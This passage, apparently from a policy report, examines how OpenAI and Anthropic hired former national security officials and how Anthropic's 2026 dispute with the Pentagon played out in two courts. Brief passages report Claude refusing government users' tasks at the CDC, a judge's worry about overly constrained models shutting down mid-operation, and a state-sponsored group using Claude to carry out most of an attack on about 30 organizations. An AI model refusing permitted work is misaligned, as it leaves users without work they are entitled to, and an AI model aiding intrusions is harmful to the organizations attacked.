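All of these percentages assume that the Pentagon spent the full ceiling, but it initially committed only a tiny part of that amount. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the Pentagon committed just under $2 million to OpenAI when it made the award. At its sales rate that month, OpenAI earned as much in less than two hours. Anthropic's agreement also began with $1,999,998, according to HigherGov, a website that tracks government contracts.

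As of March 31, 2026, HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, the entry for OpenAI's agreement, still showed about $2 million committed. The Pentagon had extended the possible end date by a year, to June 2027, and the listed value had risen by one dollar.

That record may be incomplete. Agreements of this kind do not appear in the government's main public spending database, and the contract papers The Intercept obtained show that the Pentagon kept adding work and redacted the descriptions of it. Some of the money could be in classified budgets. Still, no public evidence suggests that OpenAI or Anthropic earned close to $200 million in the first year of these agreements.

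Short-term revenue is therefore a weak explanation for the hiring at the two companies that recruited the most former officials. In August 2025, the government's purchasing agency announced that Anthropic would offer its product to federal agencies for $1 (GSA, 2025), which a company in urgent need of government cash would not do.

A company might hire former officials before it has defense contracts in order to win customers who will pay later, which is a much stronger version of the argument that these hires are about revenue. The nine companies in the Bulletin's analysis had more than $5.8 billion set aside for their Pentagon work in the last fiscal year, and Palantir's defense revenue had grown by an average of 50% a year for a decade. Given Palantir's growth, a new supplier could reasonably expect a small prototype contract to grow too. Hiring people who know the Pentagon then makes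 sense, since they cost little compared with training a model and the contracts might last for decades.

### Evidence from older defense firms

In *The Value of the Revolving Door* (2014), economists Simon Luechinger and Christoph Moser measured what such appointments are worth to ordinary defense contractors. They studied Senate-confirmed Defense Department appointees from six US administrations. Around the announcement of each appointment, they measured how far a company's share price moved beyond what the rest of the market would predict, which is called an "abnormal return."

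Investors evidently thought Pentagon connections were worth money, because a company's share price rose abnormally when one of its people took a Pentagon post or when it hired a former Pentagon appointee. For the moves into government, the gains were larger when the post was more senior or the announcement less expected. Close competitors' shares showed no such effect, so good news for the whole industry is unlikely to explain the gains.

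That finding does not apply directly to the AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had no publicly traded shares when they made the hires in the table. Alphabet and Meta did, but both companies are very large. A 1% rise in Alphabet's share price would have added about a hundred times the ceiling of its 2025 AI agreement to its market value, and ordinary news about advertising can move the price that much. Many of the hires also differ from the people Luechinger and Moser studied, who were political appointees. Nakasone, a career officer, would not have been in their sample.

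A traditional contractor may also get most of its revenue from the government, so a slightly better chance at a contract matters a great deal to its shareholders. OpenAI and Anthropic got most of theirs from businesses and consumers. A share price also measures only what investors expect. When a company hires a former Pentagon official, investors may expect the official's contacts to help it win contracts, or they may have just learned that the company plans to seek defense work. Either would raise the share price, so even a clear jump in OpenAI's shares after Nakasone's appointment would not have shown whether such hires cause a company's turn to defense or follow it.

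## Whether the hires changed how companies describe AI

In June 2023 Sam Altman spoke by video to a conference in Beijing and said he hoped Chinese researchers would help make AI safe. Thirteen months later he wrote in *The Washington Post* that either democracies or authoritarian governments would shape the technology's future. Between the two statements, OpenAI hired Katrina Mulligan, a former Pentagon official, and put Paul Nakasone on its board. But by then the government and people who had never worked in it were making the same argument, so the timing doesn't show that Mulligan and Nakasone caused the change.

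The national security framing combines four claims, and people can accept one without the others. Someone who thinks AI will transform military power might want a treaty with China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wants America to lead but also to sell chips to China. The table dates each claim by its first clear statement in the two companies' main public documents.

| Claim | Anthropic | OpenAI | Former officials with experience of the subject |
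|---|---|---|---|
| AI will change the balance of power between countries | July 2023 | July 2024 | Hurd at OpenAI, 2021; Sellitto at Anthropic, by August 2023 |
| Democracies must stay ahead | July 2023, as an American lead; October 2024, as a coalition | July 2024 | Mulligan and Nakasone at OpenAI, early to mid-2024 |
| China must not get advanced chips | July 2023, without naming China; January 2025, by name | March 2025 | Chhabra at Anthropic, 2025 |
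| AI companies should help arm democracies | October 2024 | October 2024, in general terms | Mulligan and Baker at OpenAI, 2024; Fontaine, Chhabra and the advisory council at Anthropic, 2025 |

At OpenAI most of the officials arrived before the new language. At Anthropic most of them arrived after it.

### Dario Amodei's testimony and essays

On July 25, 2023, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a Senate subcommittee that AI's growing skill in science and engineering could "change the balance of power between nations" within two or three years. He added in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (Amodei, 2023) that giving up the technology in the United States would hand it to "adversaries who do not share our values." He asked the government to secure the supply chain, including the lithography machines that print circuits onto chips, the chips themselves, and the trained models.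 He did not name China or propose supplying the military.

He was more worried that AI could soon help someone carry out a biological attack. He wanted the government to require safety tests for new models, even if that slowed AI development substantially. Controlling the supply chain would give America "enough breathing room" to impose strict standards on its own companies without losing its lead.

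Former officials may have influenced this testimony. Michael Sellitto, the former NSC official, may already have been at Anthropic. Amodei also cited Senate testimony given that March by Jason Matheny, who soon became one of Anthropic's trustees. Matheny had founded Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published research on restricting China's access to chip-making tools. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder and former journalist, had been a fellow there, and so had Tarun Chhabra, according to the Aspen Security Forum. Anthropic's founders could therefore have picked up these ideas from people they already knew, without hiring them.

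Amodei first wrote openly about military power in "Machines of Loving Grace," an October 2024 essay mostly about the good AI could do. He proposed an "entente" in which democracies would build powerful AI quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment from their adversaries. They would use AI to gain "robust military superiority (the stick)" and offer its benefits to countries that supported them (the carrot). He hoped that even their worst adversaries would eventually find it better to stop competing and accept the same offer.

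Richard Fontaine, Chhabra and the advisory council joined Anthropic after this essay. But Anthropic had made its exceptions for intelligence agencies four months before it was published, so Amodei was partly giving a rationale for work the company had already agreed to do.

In January 2025 he argued for stronger chip controls in a *Wall Street Journal* article written with Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. Pottinger did not work for Anthropic, but his name could help persuade the incoming administration.

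Later that month the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that came close to American ones at a lower cost, and many people concluded that chip controls had failed. Amodei replied that the controls had become "even more existentially important." *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, a LessWrong post, excerpts his argument that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would require millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get that many chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time. The post objected that China could steal the first such models. But China would still need chips to run them, and might not have enough to compete.

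### Altman's "democratic AI"

Altman made his case in the *Post* on July 25, 2024. *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’* (Ma, 2024) quotes him as writing, "There is no third option." According to Axios (2024), he asked for better protection against the theft of model weights, many more data centers and power plants, clear rules on exports and foreign investment, and new international institutions for AI.

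Nakasone could have influenced the request about theft, since OpenAI had appointed him six weeks earlier to help with that problem. The request for data centers had an obvious commercial purpose, because Altman had been seeking enormous investments in chips and computing since at least the start of the year. The international institutions he proposed included a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, an idea he had been promoting since 2023, before either recruit arrived.

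GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* called Altman's argument "not new" but found his policy proposals more detailed than before. If that is right, the recruits are more likely to have helped with the proposals than with the argument.

As a congressman, Will Hurd helped draft a national AI strategy that presented the technology as a competition with China, but OpenAI did not make that competition central to its public arguments while he was on its board.

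### Leopold Aschenbrenner and other outsiders

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had never worked in government, published the most forceful version of the framing in June 2024. *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays about 165 pages long, appeared two months after OpenAI fired him and seven weeks before Altman's article.

Aschenbrenner argued that AI could be doing the work of AI researchers by about 2027. Hundreds of millions of automated researchers might then make a decade of progress in a year or less and produce superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. The first country to have it would gain a decisive military advantage, so even a lead of a few months could matter. He thought the American companies were in effect giving their secrets to China through poor security, and he wanted them to lock down their laboratories and build their largest data centers in the United States or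 allied democracies. He expected the government eventually to take charge through something like the Manhattan Project.

He was less confident than Amodei that chip controls would hold China back, and he worried more about theft. He also went further than either chief executive on the role of government, since putting the most advanced AI research under national security control is a much bigger step than selling software to the Pentagon.

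In *The Hopium Wars*, published in October 2024, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark, who opposes this approach, described Aschenbrenner's work as influential. It is difficult to show that Altman took anything from it. But Aschenbrenner, then a researcher at OpenAI, had made part of the argument to people there in his 2023 security memo, before Mulligan or Nakasone arrived.

Other technology executives were saying similar things. Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI and later went to run Meta's AI work, also had no government career. A week before Amodei's Senate appearance, he testified to a House Armed Services subcommittee about AI and competition with China. In January 2025, Scale AI told President Trump in a newspaper advertisement that America had to win "the AI war."

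### What the government had already said

The government was trying to deny China advanced chips before any of these statements. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States needed "as large of a lead as possible" in certain basic technologies, including advanced chips. The next month, the Commerce Department restricted sales of AI chips and chip-making tools to China, before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

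Chhabra worked on those controls at the NSC. He recalled in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that the policy was focused in large part on the development of language models, but that officials found it easier to explain that the same chips went into computers for designing weapons. So people in the White House were thinking of language models as a strategic technology when few members of the public had used one.

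On October 24, 2024, Biden issued the first national security memorandum on AI. Its "fundamental premise," according to the White House's *FACT SHEET* (2024), was that advances at the frontier of AI would soon significantly affect national security and foreign policy. Amodei had told the Senate much the same fifteen months earlier. The government could have got this idea from the companies, or both could have got it from the same researchers.

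OpenAI (2024) published a statement the same day agreeing with the memorandum that the country needed more chips, electricity and data centers. It also said that supporting "U.S. and allied efforts" to develop AI in line with democratic values was essential to its mission, as quoted in MediaPost's *OpenAI Moves To Support Federal Agencies, Prevention Of Cyberattacks*. By then, Mulligan and Sasha Baker held jobs that would normally involve helping to write such a statement. But OpenAI also had a simpler reason to publish it, since the memorandum had just told potential customers to use more AI.

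### Tarun Chhabra's effect on Anthropic

Anthropic already wanted tighter export controls when Chhabra joined it after leaving the NSC. He could have changed what the company wanted, how specific its requests were, or who listened to them.

There is little sign that Chhabra changed Anthropic's policy goals. Amodei asked Congress in 2023 to secure chips and lithography machines, and his January 2025 article with Pottinger appeared while Chhabra was still at the White House. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, from January 2026, Amodei still considered blocking chips and chip-making tools perhaps the most important single step.

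Anthropic's requests did become much more precise in 2025. In March it asked the Trump administration to extend export controls to the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the existing limits. Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025) reports that Anthropic also wanted countries to sign anti-smuggling agreements before hosting certain data centers with more than 50,000 American chips.

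The next month Anthropic commented on the "diffusion rule," which the Biden administration had issued in January to limit chip sales by sorting countries into three tiers. Buyers in the middle tier could purchase the equivalent of up to 1,700 Nvidia H100 chips, worth roughly $40 million, without a license. Its *Securing America's compute advantage* (2025) recommended lowering that threshold because smugglers could make repeated purchases just below it.

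Chhabra's part in these two submissions is uncertain because the date he joined Anthropic is not public. Varnham O'Regan reports in *As Tech Leaders Flatter Trump, Anthropic Takes a Cooler Approach* that the company hired several former Biden staffers early in 2025. If Chhabra had joined by April, he was helping Anthropic defend a rule written while he led export control policy. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May.

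Chhabra's influence is easier to see by the end of 2025. In the September ChinaTalk interview, he divided competition with China into three races: to build the best models, to spread them around the world, and to put them to use. He organized his December Senate testimony for Anthropic, *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (Chhabra, 2025), around the same three. He had also told ChinaTalk that the next controls should cover components and servicing for chip-making machines, and in the testimony he asked for Chinese chip factories to lose access to allied tools, components and servicing. He also wanted to stop American factories from using Chinese tools, because using them gave Chinese toolmakers valuable information and market share.

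This is much more detailed than Amodei's 2023 list, and it required knowledge that few people at an AI company would have. Machines already in a Chinese factory need spare parts and visits from engineers, so banning only new sales leaves the factory running. Chhabra had negotiated with the countries that make such machines. He told the senators that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough. He was criticizing a policy he had led, and the criticism was also convenient to make before a Republican-controlled Senate.

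He also gave Anthropic a more authoritative witness. After the Senate hearing, he testified in February 2026 to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The commission's biography of him put his Hoover Institution fellowship in the heading and mentioned his job at Anthropic below, so a reader might not have realized at first that he worked for a company with a stake in the subject.

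Chhabra had urged the administration not to sell China chips as powerful as Nvidia's H200. However, six days after Chhabra testified to the Senate, President Trump said he would allow H200 sales to China.

### How OpenAI's meaning of "democratic" changed

OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House used this framing without a former security official in charge. It described China as determined to overtake the United States in AI by 2030 and contrasted "democratic AI" with AI built under the Chinese Communist Party (Lehane, 2025). Chris Lehane, who signed it as the company's vice president for global affairs, is a political strategist who worked in the Clinton White House and at Airbnb.

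He then cited that contest to support requests that had little to do with defense. State lawmakers had proposed 781 AI bills that year, and he wanted companies that cooperated voluntarily with the federal government to be exempt from state rules on the security of frontier models. He also wanted them to remain free to train on copyrighted material, arguing that Chinese companies would do so regardless. He supported banning exports to China but wanted to remove limits on how much computing power friendly countries could buy. Anthropic, citing the same rivalry, was asking for tighter limits on many countries.

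In that document "democratic" meant a free market, freedom for developers and users, and preventing governments from using AI to control their citizens. By 2026 OpenAI emphasized the last of these more. In July it said democratic societies should be able to use AI to protect people and infrastructure, but in ways that preserve accountability. The next month, in *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (2026), it promised $5 million in training, technical support and credits to public bodies that oversee governments' use of AI. It also plans to test tools that would let authorized reviewers examine the inputs and outputs behind a decision made with AI.

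Former officials were more directly involved in the wording of the July principles than in that of Altman's 2024 article. David Kris helped run the drafting of the principles, and Mulligan had dealt with the Snowden disclosures at the White House. In the principles, OpenAI attributed the "evolution in our approach" to changes in AI capabilities, safeguards and threats, and did not mention new staff. If the former officials influenced the wording, they seem to have led OpenAI to say more about the dangers of government power.

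Amodei's language developed in a similar way. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he supported "arming democracies" but ranked democracies second, after China, among the governments that might misuse AI. He called domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate and urged great caution about fully autonomous weapons.

### A real contest, or a race the companies encourage

There is good evidence that the rivalry is real. Chhabra told the Senate that Anthropic had detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to attack about 30 organizations in September 2025. The model carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, and people stepped in mainly for strategic decisions. The assessment is Anthropic's own and supports its case for controls, but it was also an embarrassing admission about its product.

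In *The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark argued that racing was the wrong response to the rivalry between Western countries and China. If Western countries tried to win, he thought, China would do the same and both would neglect safety. He expected developers to build AI that matches people at essentially all mental tasks before anyone knew how to control it. He called this a "suicide race" because the country that got there first would lose along with everyone else. He proposed that each country set binding safety standards out of self-interest, allow AI tools that met them, and hold back more general systems until their makers could show they were controllable.

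The best reply is in Amodei's 2023 testimony, where he argued that a country with a comfortable lead has time to be careful. This only works if the leading country uses that time for safety. Amodei asked for mandatory testing in 2023, and in July 2026 he again combined that request with a call to slow China's AI development (Shepard and Eastland, *Anthropic’s Amodei rejects open model ban, calls for testing*). In its 2025 submission, OpenAI used the rivalry with China to argue for fewer rules. Much also depends on whether someone fears losing control of AI more than permanent authoritarian rule, and neither Tegmark nor Amodei can measure those risks.

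Some critics of chip controls accept the aim of staying ahead. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that the restrictions may have sped up China's progress by pushing its engineers to do more with less computing power. In the ChinaTalk interview, Chhabra answered this argument by asking where China would be if it had the chips as well as its engineers and electricity. He has a point, because efficient methods work even better with more chips, but he cannot show how far ahead China would have been.

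Other critics think the framing mainly serves the companies. Current Affairs called Amodei's division of the world into good democracies and bad autocracies "shockingly simplistic." The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*, a critique of how companies talk about human-level AI, calls the term "AGI" central to their marketing and singles out Amodei's image of "geniuses in a data center." A company that presents its product as decisive for national survival can expect more attention from investors and officials.

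The charge of seeking favor fits OpenAI's 2025 submission well, since Lehane opened it with a quotation from Trump and requested several things that would help the business. It fits Anthropic less well. Chip controls hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors, but the company also stopped serving majority Chinese-owned businesses anywhere in the world and lost customers as a result. On chips, it disagreed with Nvidia and eventually with Trump's policy. Varnham O'Regan reports that hiring former Biden officials had already irritated the administration, and by June 2025 Anthropic was close to hiring a Republican to run its government relations.

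## The 2026 break between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic was in good standing with the Pentagon when the two began to argue over contract terms in the fall of 2025. The military had been using its Claude Gov models since March 2025, and the Pentagon gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic also employed former White House security staff and had a council of retired officials. By March 2026, the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk, a legal finding that a supplier endangers national security systems. The dispute is therefore a good test of how much former officials can help a company in a conflict with the government.

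### The demand for "all lawful uses"

The argument began over GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for generative AI. The department told Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and make Claude available to the military and its contractors "for all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop most of them, and by January 2026 its terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. The company refused to lift its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which a model could pick a target and attack it without a person deciding.

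Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons because it considered current models too unreliable. Its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) argued that using them in such weapons would endanger soldiers and civilians. The company might therefore change its position if models improved. It objected to mass surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights, and thought the law had not caught up with AI. American agencies can lawfully buy location records and browsing histories from data brokers. Analysts could never read them all, but a model could combine them into a profile of every person in a city, and a contract that allowed "all lawful uses" would have permitted this.

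Emil Michael, a former Uber executive and the under secretary for research and engineering, led the talks for the Pentagon. *Are Biden-Era AI Ties Behind Pentagon Showdown In Trump’s War Department?*, published by the conservative news site The Daily Wire, quotes his complaint that Anthropic's earlier contracts ruled out planning a strike or even moving a satellite. Anthropic offered exceptions for cases such as a drone swarm or a Chinese hypersonic missile. Michael replied that he could not "predict for the next twenty years" everything the military might need.

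He had a point, since a commander under attack cannot wait for a supplier to interpret its terms. But the Pentagon also said it had no interest in mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. If so, it would have lost little by writing both limits into the contract. The two sides were mostly arguing about who had the right to set limits.

On January 9, Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. After that, Michael could hardly accept Anthropic's limits without an exception from Hegseth, his boss, no matter how well Anthropic's staff knew the department.

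Two episodes made the Pentagon more suspicious. Michael asked whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile headed for the United States, according to *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, a *Washington Post* story published in *The Philadelphia Inquirer*. A defense official said Dario Amodei had replied that the Pentagon could call and they would work it out. Anthropic called the official's account "patently false" and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defense.

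Michael later swore that at a meeting on December 4, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. AIChief reports that Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, swore that nobody at the company had asked for a role in approving operations. They may have been describing the same offer. Anthropic could have thought that granting exceptions on request was flexible, while a general would probably have heard a demand for a veto.

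The other episode followed the January raid in which American forces captured Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader. The military had used Claude through Palantir in the raid. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reports a senior official's claim that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir about the raid in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic denied this. Court papers describe what appears to be the same incident, and the government did not dispute that Amodei had told it that Anthropic had no objection.

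### The ultimatum and the designation

On February 24, Amodei and Heck met Hegseth and other Pentagon officials. According to Heck's sworn account, which the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable," but said other vendors had never raised them.

He gave the company until 5 p.m. on Friday, February 27, to accept "all lawful uses." If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to supply what national defense requires. The threats were contradictory, because the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to the military and the second that it was essential.

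Amodei refused publicly on February 26, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. Michael accused him on X of having a "God-complex." The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump denounced Anthropic as a radical left company and ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. He gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out.

A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation. He added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic." Taken literally, that would have stopped Amazon and Google, both military suppliers, from selling Anthropic the computing power it depends on. The government later conceded in court that no law authorized that part of the order.

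Afterward, Michael wrote a four-page risk assessment dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the formal determination the next day. On March 4, the day Anthropic received the notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Two days later he said on X that there was no active negotiation, and the following week he told CNBC there was "no chance" of new talks, according to AIChief.

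### What Heck and Chhabra could do

Heck's experience on the National Security Council staff did not change Hegseth's position at the February 24 meeting. She was more useful afterward as a witness, when the judge in California relied on her account of the meeting and on the "very close" email she had submitted to the court. But any executive at the meeting could have provided the same evidence.

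The Daily Wire reports that Tarun Chhabra's national security team was involved in the negotiations but doesn't describe what he did. The best record of the talks is a series of emails between Amodei and Michael that the Pentagon filed in court. Between December 4 and March 4, the two men argued over the issues and traded draft contract language. Chhabra may have helped write Anthropic's drafts, but Amodei, the chief executive, evidently did much of the negotiating himself.

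The Daily Wire also quoted a public remark by Chhabra to support Michael's fear that Anthropic might shut Claude down during an operation. Speaking about Russian, Chinese and North Korean use of AI models, Chhabra had said, "We catch them. We turn it off." Anthropic can cut off foreign hackers because they use its ordinary service, but it had no comparable way to shut Claude down on the Pentagon's classified networks.

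The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains America's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause work that used Claude and issued stop-work orders to Anthropic. Two former heads of the agency sat on Anthropic's advisory council, but the current head had to follow the president's order.

Many former officials who did not work for Anthropic also took its side. Leon Panetta, a former defense secretary, supported it in a court brief, as did groups of former senior security officials, service secretaries and retired officers.

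### OpenAI's agreement of February 27

As its talks with Anthropic were failing, the Pentagon reportedly turned to Joseph Larson, who led OpenAI's government work. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff on the afternoon of February 27 that a deal was emerging, and announced it a few hours later.

At that staff meeting, Sasha Baker or Katrina Mulligan (Goldman's source did not specify which) blamed the break on Amodei for offending Pentagon leaders, including with blog posts. The explanation was convenient for OpenAI, but it also matches a federal judge's finding six months later that Anthropic's public statements were a substantial reason for the designation. The former officials at OpenAI seem to have understood the Pentagon's leaders fairly well.

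OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" terms and published three limits of its own: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. It said Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk and asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the same terms. On March 2, after three days of criticism, OpenAI announced additional contract language on surveillance.

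| Subject | Anthropic's position | OpenAI's contract, as first published | OpenAI's March 2 amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No mass surveillance, even if lawful | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information, as existing law defines it | No deliberate surveillance, including with purchased personal data |
| Autonomous weapons | No fully autonomous weapons | No independent direction of weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control | No change announced |
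| Pentagon intelligence agencies | Could use Claude for foreign intelligence | Could use the models within existing law | Excluded, including the NSA, unless they sign a new agreement |
| Enforcement on classified networks | By contract only | Cloud only, with OpenAI's safety software and cleared staff | No change announced |

Anthropic wanted firmer promises from the Pentagon than OpenAI did, but had no way to check that the Pentagon kept them. OpenAI accepted looser wording and kept more technical control. Altman told employees that if a model refused a task, the government would not force OpenAI to make it comply. Amodei called OpenAI's safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo.

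The wording on weapons is the weaker part of OpenAI's contract because it lets the Pentagon decide, through its own policy, when a weapon needs a human in control. OpenAI said fully autonomous weapons would be impossible anyway, because they would need a model running on the weapon and the contract covers only cloud deployment. A drone that has lost its connection would need an onboard model, but a weapon with a working data link could in principle take instructions from a model in a data center.

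*OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (Nolan, 2026) describes the legal criticism of the original surveillance terms. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, pointed out that the law still allowed AI analysis of purchased data. He also said that nothing OpenAI had published would stop the Pentagon from changing the policies the contract relied on.

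OpenAI says its contract refers to those laws and policies as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it. But the contract text it published gives a version date only for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons.

Mike Masnick, who founded the technology blog Techdirt, pointed to Executive Order 12333, which agencies use to collect communications abroad, sometimes picking up Americans' messages as well. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that Mulligan had told him the contract did not cover work under Title 50, the part of US law that governs most intelligence activities. Jain said this would reduce the problem but not solve it, because some military intelligence work falls under Title 10, which governs the armed forces, and can closely resemble Title 50 work.

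The March amendment dealt directly with purchased data, Jain's main example. It still restricts only deliberate surveillance, so it may not cover information the military collects about Americans while watching someone else. OpenAI moved much closer to what Anthropic wanted on surveillance, and the Pentagon accepted the change within days. But the new language begins by referring to existing law, so the Pentagon could maintain that it had not given a company power to forbid anything lawful.

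OpenAI's national security principles, published in July, are broader than Anthropic's two limits because OpenAI asks governments to preserve accountability in their use of AI generally. The principles are also harder to enforce because the Pentagon has to follow them only where a contract includes them. OpenAI also prefers to leave many of the hardest questions to the democratic process, which is closer to the Pentagon's view than to Anthropic's.

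### The reaction inside OpenAI

Current and former employees criticized the agreement on social media, and more people than usual deleted the ChatGPT app that weekend. The Information reports that Altman, Mulligan and Boaz Barak, a researcher who has worked on safety, tried to calm staff by explaining the deal in more detail.

Mulligan was well suited to this because the argument had quickly turned to the legal authorities of particular agencies, which few engineers know much about. Her explanation to Brown was more specific than anything OpenAI had yet published. But employees could not read the whole contract, so they had to trust her explanation.

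Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned in early March. She said the company should have deliberated more before accepting the risks of surveillance without judicial oversight and of lethal weapons acting without human authorization. Other employees objected but stayed. Some OpenAI and Google staff, acting in a personal capacity, supported Anthropic in a court brief.

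### Were Anthropic's Biden-era hires a liability?

Some of the administration's supporters blamed the people Anthropic had hired. The Daily Wire quotes David Sacks, then Trump's top AI adviser, asking where Biden's AI staff had gone to work and answering, "Anthropic." Besides Chhabra, the article names Elizabeth Kelly, who runs a team that finds beneficial uses for Claude, and Benjamin Merkel, a legislative analyst. Of the three, only Chhabra is clearly a former security official.

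The Philadelphia Inquirer also lists the Biden hires as one of several grievances. Amodei had compared selling AI chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea." Anthropic had promoted an AI safety bill in California while the White House was trying to override state AI laws, and Sacks had accused the company of "fear-mongering." Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, who studies AI in war, thought the dispute was as much about politics as about military use.

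Before the designation, Anthropic had tried to improve its relations with Republicans. It hired a former aide to Secretary of State Marco Rubio as a lobbyist. In February 2026, shortly before the designation, it appointed Chris Liddell, a deputy chief of staff in Trump's first term, to its board. It also sought money from 1789 Capital, where Donald Trump Jr. is a partner, but the firm turned it down.

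The contract terms explain the failure to reach a deal more simply. OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted "all lawful purposes" and kept their Pentagon business. Anthropic had already started hiring Biden's staff when the Pentagon gave it a contract in July 2025, so those hires did not disqualify it then. Mulligan and Baker had also held senior Pentagon posts under Biden, and the Pentagon still chose OpenAI. When Michael explained in his memo why he thought the risk had grown, he cited Anthropic's terms, its alleged demand for an approval role, its statements to the press and its questions about a military operation, but not anyone's previous job.

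But the terms don't explain the severity of the government's response. Dean Ball, a former Trump AI adviser, said the obvious solution was to cancel the contract. Trump and Hegseth instead used openly political language and tried to cut Anthropic off from the whole government and every military supplier. The Biden hires may have added to their hostility, but the evidence is mostly Sacks's remark and reports that the hires had annoyed the administration. That is too little to treat the hires as a main cause.

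### Why two courts disagreed

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two different laws, and Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts. A California judge ruled for the company on August 27, 2026. Four weeks later, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled against it.

| | California, August 27 | Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Judges | Rita Lin | Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao; Karen Henderson dissented |
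| Law | A defense purchasing law that Congress passed after 2010 concerns about attacks on military systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose sabotage it covers | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Actions under review | Trump's order, Hegseth's ban on dealing with Anthropic, and the designation | The exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain |
| Free speech | Unlawful retaliation | No retaliation |
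| Due process | Anthropic should have had notice and a chance to respond first | Prompt notice and a later chance to respond were enough |

The difference in wording explains part of the disagreement. Lin thought Congress wrote "an adversary" with covert attacks in mind, such as a supplier hiding malicious code, which is very different from a company openly refusing a contract term.

In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit applied a law that covers "any person." Judge Katsas relied on the fact that Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had sometimes stopped it from doing what government users asked. The dispute over the overseas operation had also left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work when needed. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his warning about "overly constrained AI models shutting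 down unexpectedly" during important operations.

Lin had drawn different conclusions from some of the same facts. The best-documented refusals were at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The Pentagon and outside cloud providers test each Claude model before the military can use it, and a deployed model does not change by itself. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere during an operation and argued instead that a future version might contain hidden changes. Lin answered that many defense software suppliers could also make hidden changes.

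On free speech, the courts disagreed about why Hegseth had acted. Katsas wrote that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. Lin's evidence of retaliation is hard to dismiss. The Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's limits for two years without calling them a security risk, and Hegseth threatened the designation only after the argument became public. In his memo, Michael repeatedly complained about the company's statements to the press. He also wrote the risk assessment while negotiating with Anthropic, although Pentagon rules assign such assessments to the under secretary for intelligence.

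Lin was also judging much broader actions. A ban that covers every agency and every military supplier is easier to see as punishment than a decision to keep one product out of the Pentagon's own systems. Even she agreed that the Pentagon could lawfully choose another supplier.

The judges' political backgrounds may matter too. President Biden appointed Lin, and Trump appointed Katsas and Rao, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*. Henderson, also a Republican appointee, dissented, so party affiliation does not explain every vote.

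Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, had filed a brief for the government. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier keeps control over lawful military uses. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, worried more about the Washington ruling. Its *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that the ruling widens the meaning of "supply chain risk" and leaves contractors with less certainty.

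### What has happened since

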